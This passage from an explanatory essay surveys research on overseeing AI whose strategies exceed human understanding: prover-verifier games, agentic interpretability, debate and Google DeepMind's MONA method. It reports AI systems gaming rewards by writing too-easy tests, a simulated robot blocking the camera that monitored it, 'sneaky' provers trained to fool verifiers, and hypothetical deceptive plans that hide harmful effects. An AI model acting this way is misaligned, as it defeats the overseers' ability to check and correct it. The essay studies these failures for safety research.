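1. They train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover to play two roles. In its helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
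3. They train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, then repeat the process.

The sneaky role stops the verifier from relying on superficial signs, such as a confident tone. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions were correct more often, and people judged them faster and more accurately, even though no person took part in the training. The sneaky solutions fooled people more often as their mistakes became subtler, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

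The method reduces accuracy, and the researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original loss at 20 percentage points. The legible model solved about 60 percent of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved about 80 percent. They propose using one model, the solver, to find a correct solution and another, the translator, to rewrite it so that a verifier can check it. Their solver got 57.0 percent of problems right, and 56.9 percent were still right after translation. A single model trained to do both jobs got only 22.3 percent right. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

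A translation can be sound even if it leaves out how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the original, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting what produced that answer. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say that legibility lets people verify a solution without considering how the model reasoned.

There are two obstacles to using this method for superhuman strategies. The training needs problems with known answers, which nobody has for strategies that people haven't found. The verifier also can't be too much weaker than the prover. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable and produced poor solutions when it had a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues think better settings might have helped, but they also suspect that training can't work if the verifier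 is weak enough. If people are that far behind a superintelligence, training it to produce solutions they can check may fail for the same reason.

### A model that teaches

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should explain themselves as a good tutor would, instead of giving every reader the same explanation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model helps the user understand it over a conversation. It tracks what the user knows and where they are confused, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question.

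Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk, building on the experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts without any description of them. This version detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres, so it invents a name for the new concept, sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions. Nobody has built this tutor, and Kim and colleagues' other examples are also hypothetical.

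Kim and colleagues accept that the approach depends on the model cooperating. A deceptive model could give people a false account of itself, and even an honest conversation might leave out something important. They suggest altering a model's activations while it explains its behavior, much as surgeons talk to awake patients while operating on their brains. If the model's account doesn't match the effects of the changes, the account is flawed.

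Conversations are also hard to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation depends on which questions the user asks, so another researcher may not be able to reproduce it. But a trial doesn't have to reproduce each conversation. Researchers could measure the tutor's explanatory effect against a self-study group, and a positive effect would show that the conversations taught people something, even if they varied widely. That trial is worth running before anyone assumes that fluent explanations work, since language models' explanations gave learners no clear advantage in the 2025 fault-finding trial.

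### Whether people decide better with an explanation

People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most, so Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an LLM's explanations on the decisions people made after reading them. People judged whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The explanations gave advice, such as to look for neatly balanced phrases, but no verdict.

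The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and used them to train a program that predicts how likely a reader is to decide correctly after seeing a given post and explanation. Then they trained a language model to write explanations that the program scored highly. Finally, they randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to different kinds of explanation or to none.

| What people saw | Estimated share of correct decisions |
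|---|---|
| The post alone | 50.2% |
| Explanations from the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Explanations trained on decisions simulated by an AI | 55.2% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

Explanations trained to match people's preferences did no better than those trained on simulated decisions. In a second task, people had to identify an American politician's party from a speech. They were right 50.7 percent of the time without help and 61.7 percent of the time with explanations trained on human decisions.

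The improvement is real, but people may only have been following the model, in the sense used for game strategies, rather than learning to spot AI writing. For AI-written posts, 81.4 percent of the trained explanations pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with under 40 percent for every other method. Readers could therefore do better just by noticing which way an explanation leaned. Readers given the trained explanations had one for every post, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without them.

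People may need feedback to learn from an AI's advice rather than just follow it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies in which people worked with an AI system. It compared each team's performance with that of its better member working alone. Teams did about 0.31 standard deviations worse than that member when people received explanations but never found out whether their decisions were right, and about 0.30 better when people received both explanations and feedback.

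The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and it rests on 24 of the 370 results. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. But the pattern makes sense, because people who see the outcomes can learn when to trust the AI's reasons. Go players who test their theories on KataGo get this kind of feedback within seconds, while a government that adopts a machine's plan for the economy might wait ten years for it and by then be unable to undo the decision.

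### Checking a plan before carrying it out

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues that people can't make a powerful AI safe by checking its plans before carrying them out. He claims that no plan is both powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems and simple enough for people to check. A plan that powerful must use something people don't know, or they could have come up with it themselves, so they can't foresee everything it will do. If the AI is trying to deceive them, it can choose a plan whose harmful effects they will miss.

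Suppose an AI provides a set of DNA sequences and asks a laboratory to make the corresponding proteins and mix them. Biologists can read every letter of the sequences, but to know whether the plan is safe, they would have to predict how proteins that have never existed will interact with one another and with living things. The AI may explain that the mixture destroys a virus, but this explanation may be true and still leave out other effects.

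Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of debate between AI systems, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky is clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also doubts that everything will depend on a single decisive plan. AI systems could instead contribute many pieces of research, including research on AI safety, and people could evaluate each piece as they evaluate one another's work.

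Batteries are a simple example of Christiano's point. Inventing a better one may take decades, but an engineer can measure in an afternoon how much energy it stores. Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, so a computer could check every step of arguments that people had failed to find. By 10 October, however, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Checking was easier than inventing, but people still had to do some of it.

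These examples don't refute Yudkowsky, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what happens after people read it, whereas most plans are good or bad because of their consequences. The engineer can measure the battery's capacity in an afternoon, but can't find out that quickly whether it will catch fire after five years.

Experience in research is also a poor guide to a proposer that is smarter than its checkers and trying to fool them. Programmers have held contests for writing harmful code that looks innocent, and reviewers can miss the trick even when they know there is one. The sneaky solutions in Kirchner's experiment suggest that machines can learn to do the same. Whether checking is easier than inventing therefore depends on the proposer's aims as well as the subject.

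On the other hand, Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard for checking a plan than people usually need. They don't have to foresee every effect of a plan if they can divide it into small steps, try each one somewhere harmless, and stop when something goes wrong. Doctors test a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to millions, even when they don't fully understand how it works. Testing in stages protects people from honest mistakes and from harm that shows up early, but not from an AI that designs the drug to pass the trial, or from a plan whose first step can't be undone. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in those cases, but he hasn't shown that they include every plan that matters.

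### Debate between AI systems

People checking an AI's plan can have a second AI look for flaws in it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. In one example, the systems debate where the judge should go on holiday, with one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport but can easily see why it matters.

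Debate saves work because the judge looks at only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose a plan depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. At each level, the critic chooses the claim it considers weakest, so the judge follows only six choices. In theory, a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that interactive proofs cover. But that result assumes that both systems argue perfectly and that the judge never misjudges the final claim.

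Experiments on whether debate helps human judges have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues' review mentions a 2022 study in which debate didn't help judges who had little time. In later studies, debate worked better than hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In most of these experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the text, but they won't be able to do that when their advantage over the judge is better reasoning.

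Debate can also fail when an argument contains a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after watching people debate physics questions. For example, suppose a 200-digit number is the product of two different 100-digit primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The debater then splits that range into ten parts and claims that none contains a divisor.

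One of these ten claims is false. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, so the debater has to guess which claim to attack and has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. It just splits the chosen part into ten again. After six rounds, the honest debater has only a one in a million chance of still being in the part with the divisor. Otherwise the judge sees a true claim and decides for the dishonest debater.

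In this case, the honest debater could win by showing the judge the quick test. It can't do that if its knowledge is a judgement it can't break down. For example, a Go program may correctly estimate that a position is lost but be unable to identify the error in a long argument for the opposite view. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed letting the critic assign a probability to each claim instead of requiring it to identify the false one. They proved that this helps when the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in those probabilities. Nobody knows how many useful arguments meet that condition.

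Even a successful debate doesn't necessarily teach the judge the strategy. The judge follows one path through the argument, which may be enough to decide whether to act but not to know what would change in another situation.

### Giving up strategies that people can't approve

Developers can also train an AI so that it has no reason to pursue plans that people don't understand. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this in 2025, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it:

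credit for step *t* = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step. An action that looks pointless or harmful can therefore earn a lot of credit if it leads to a high reward later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, *a*ₜ:

credit for step *t* = *r*ₜ + *a*ₜ

The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be, without waiting to see what it leads to. They can approve a step whose benefits come much later, as long as they can see why to expect them.

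In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the code passed the tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, that later reward no longer affected how the model learned to write tests, so training didn't encourage easy ones. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick for this to work. In another experiment, a simulated robot with ordinary training learned to block a camera monitoring it, and MONA prevented that too.

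But a system trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseers wouldn't approve. A Go professional in early 2016 would probably have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. Ordinary training could reinforce such moves because they helped win games, whatever people thought of them. With MONA, a system would learn the move only if the overseer could see its value beforehand.

How much MONA limits a system's ability therefore depends on whether people can usually recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of, which is the question that divides Yudkowsky and Christiano. If they can, a system trained this way can still become much better than they are; otherwise it will stay close to what they already know. The limit can also move as people learn. Go professionals now accept moves like Move 37, so an overseer today might approve one, but they learned the value of such moves from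 a program whose moves didn't need human approval.
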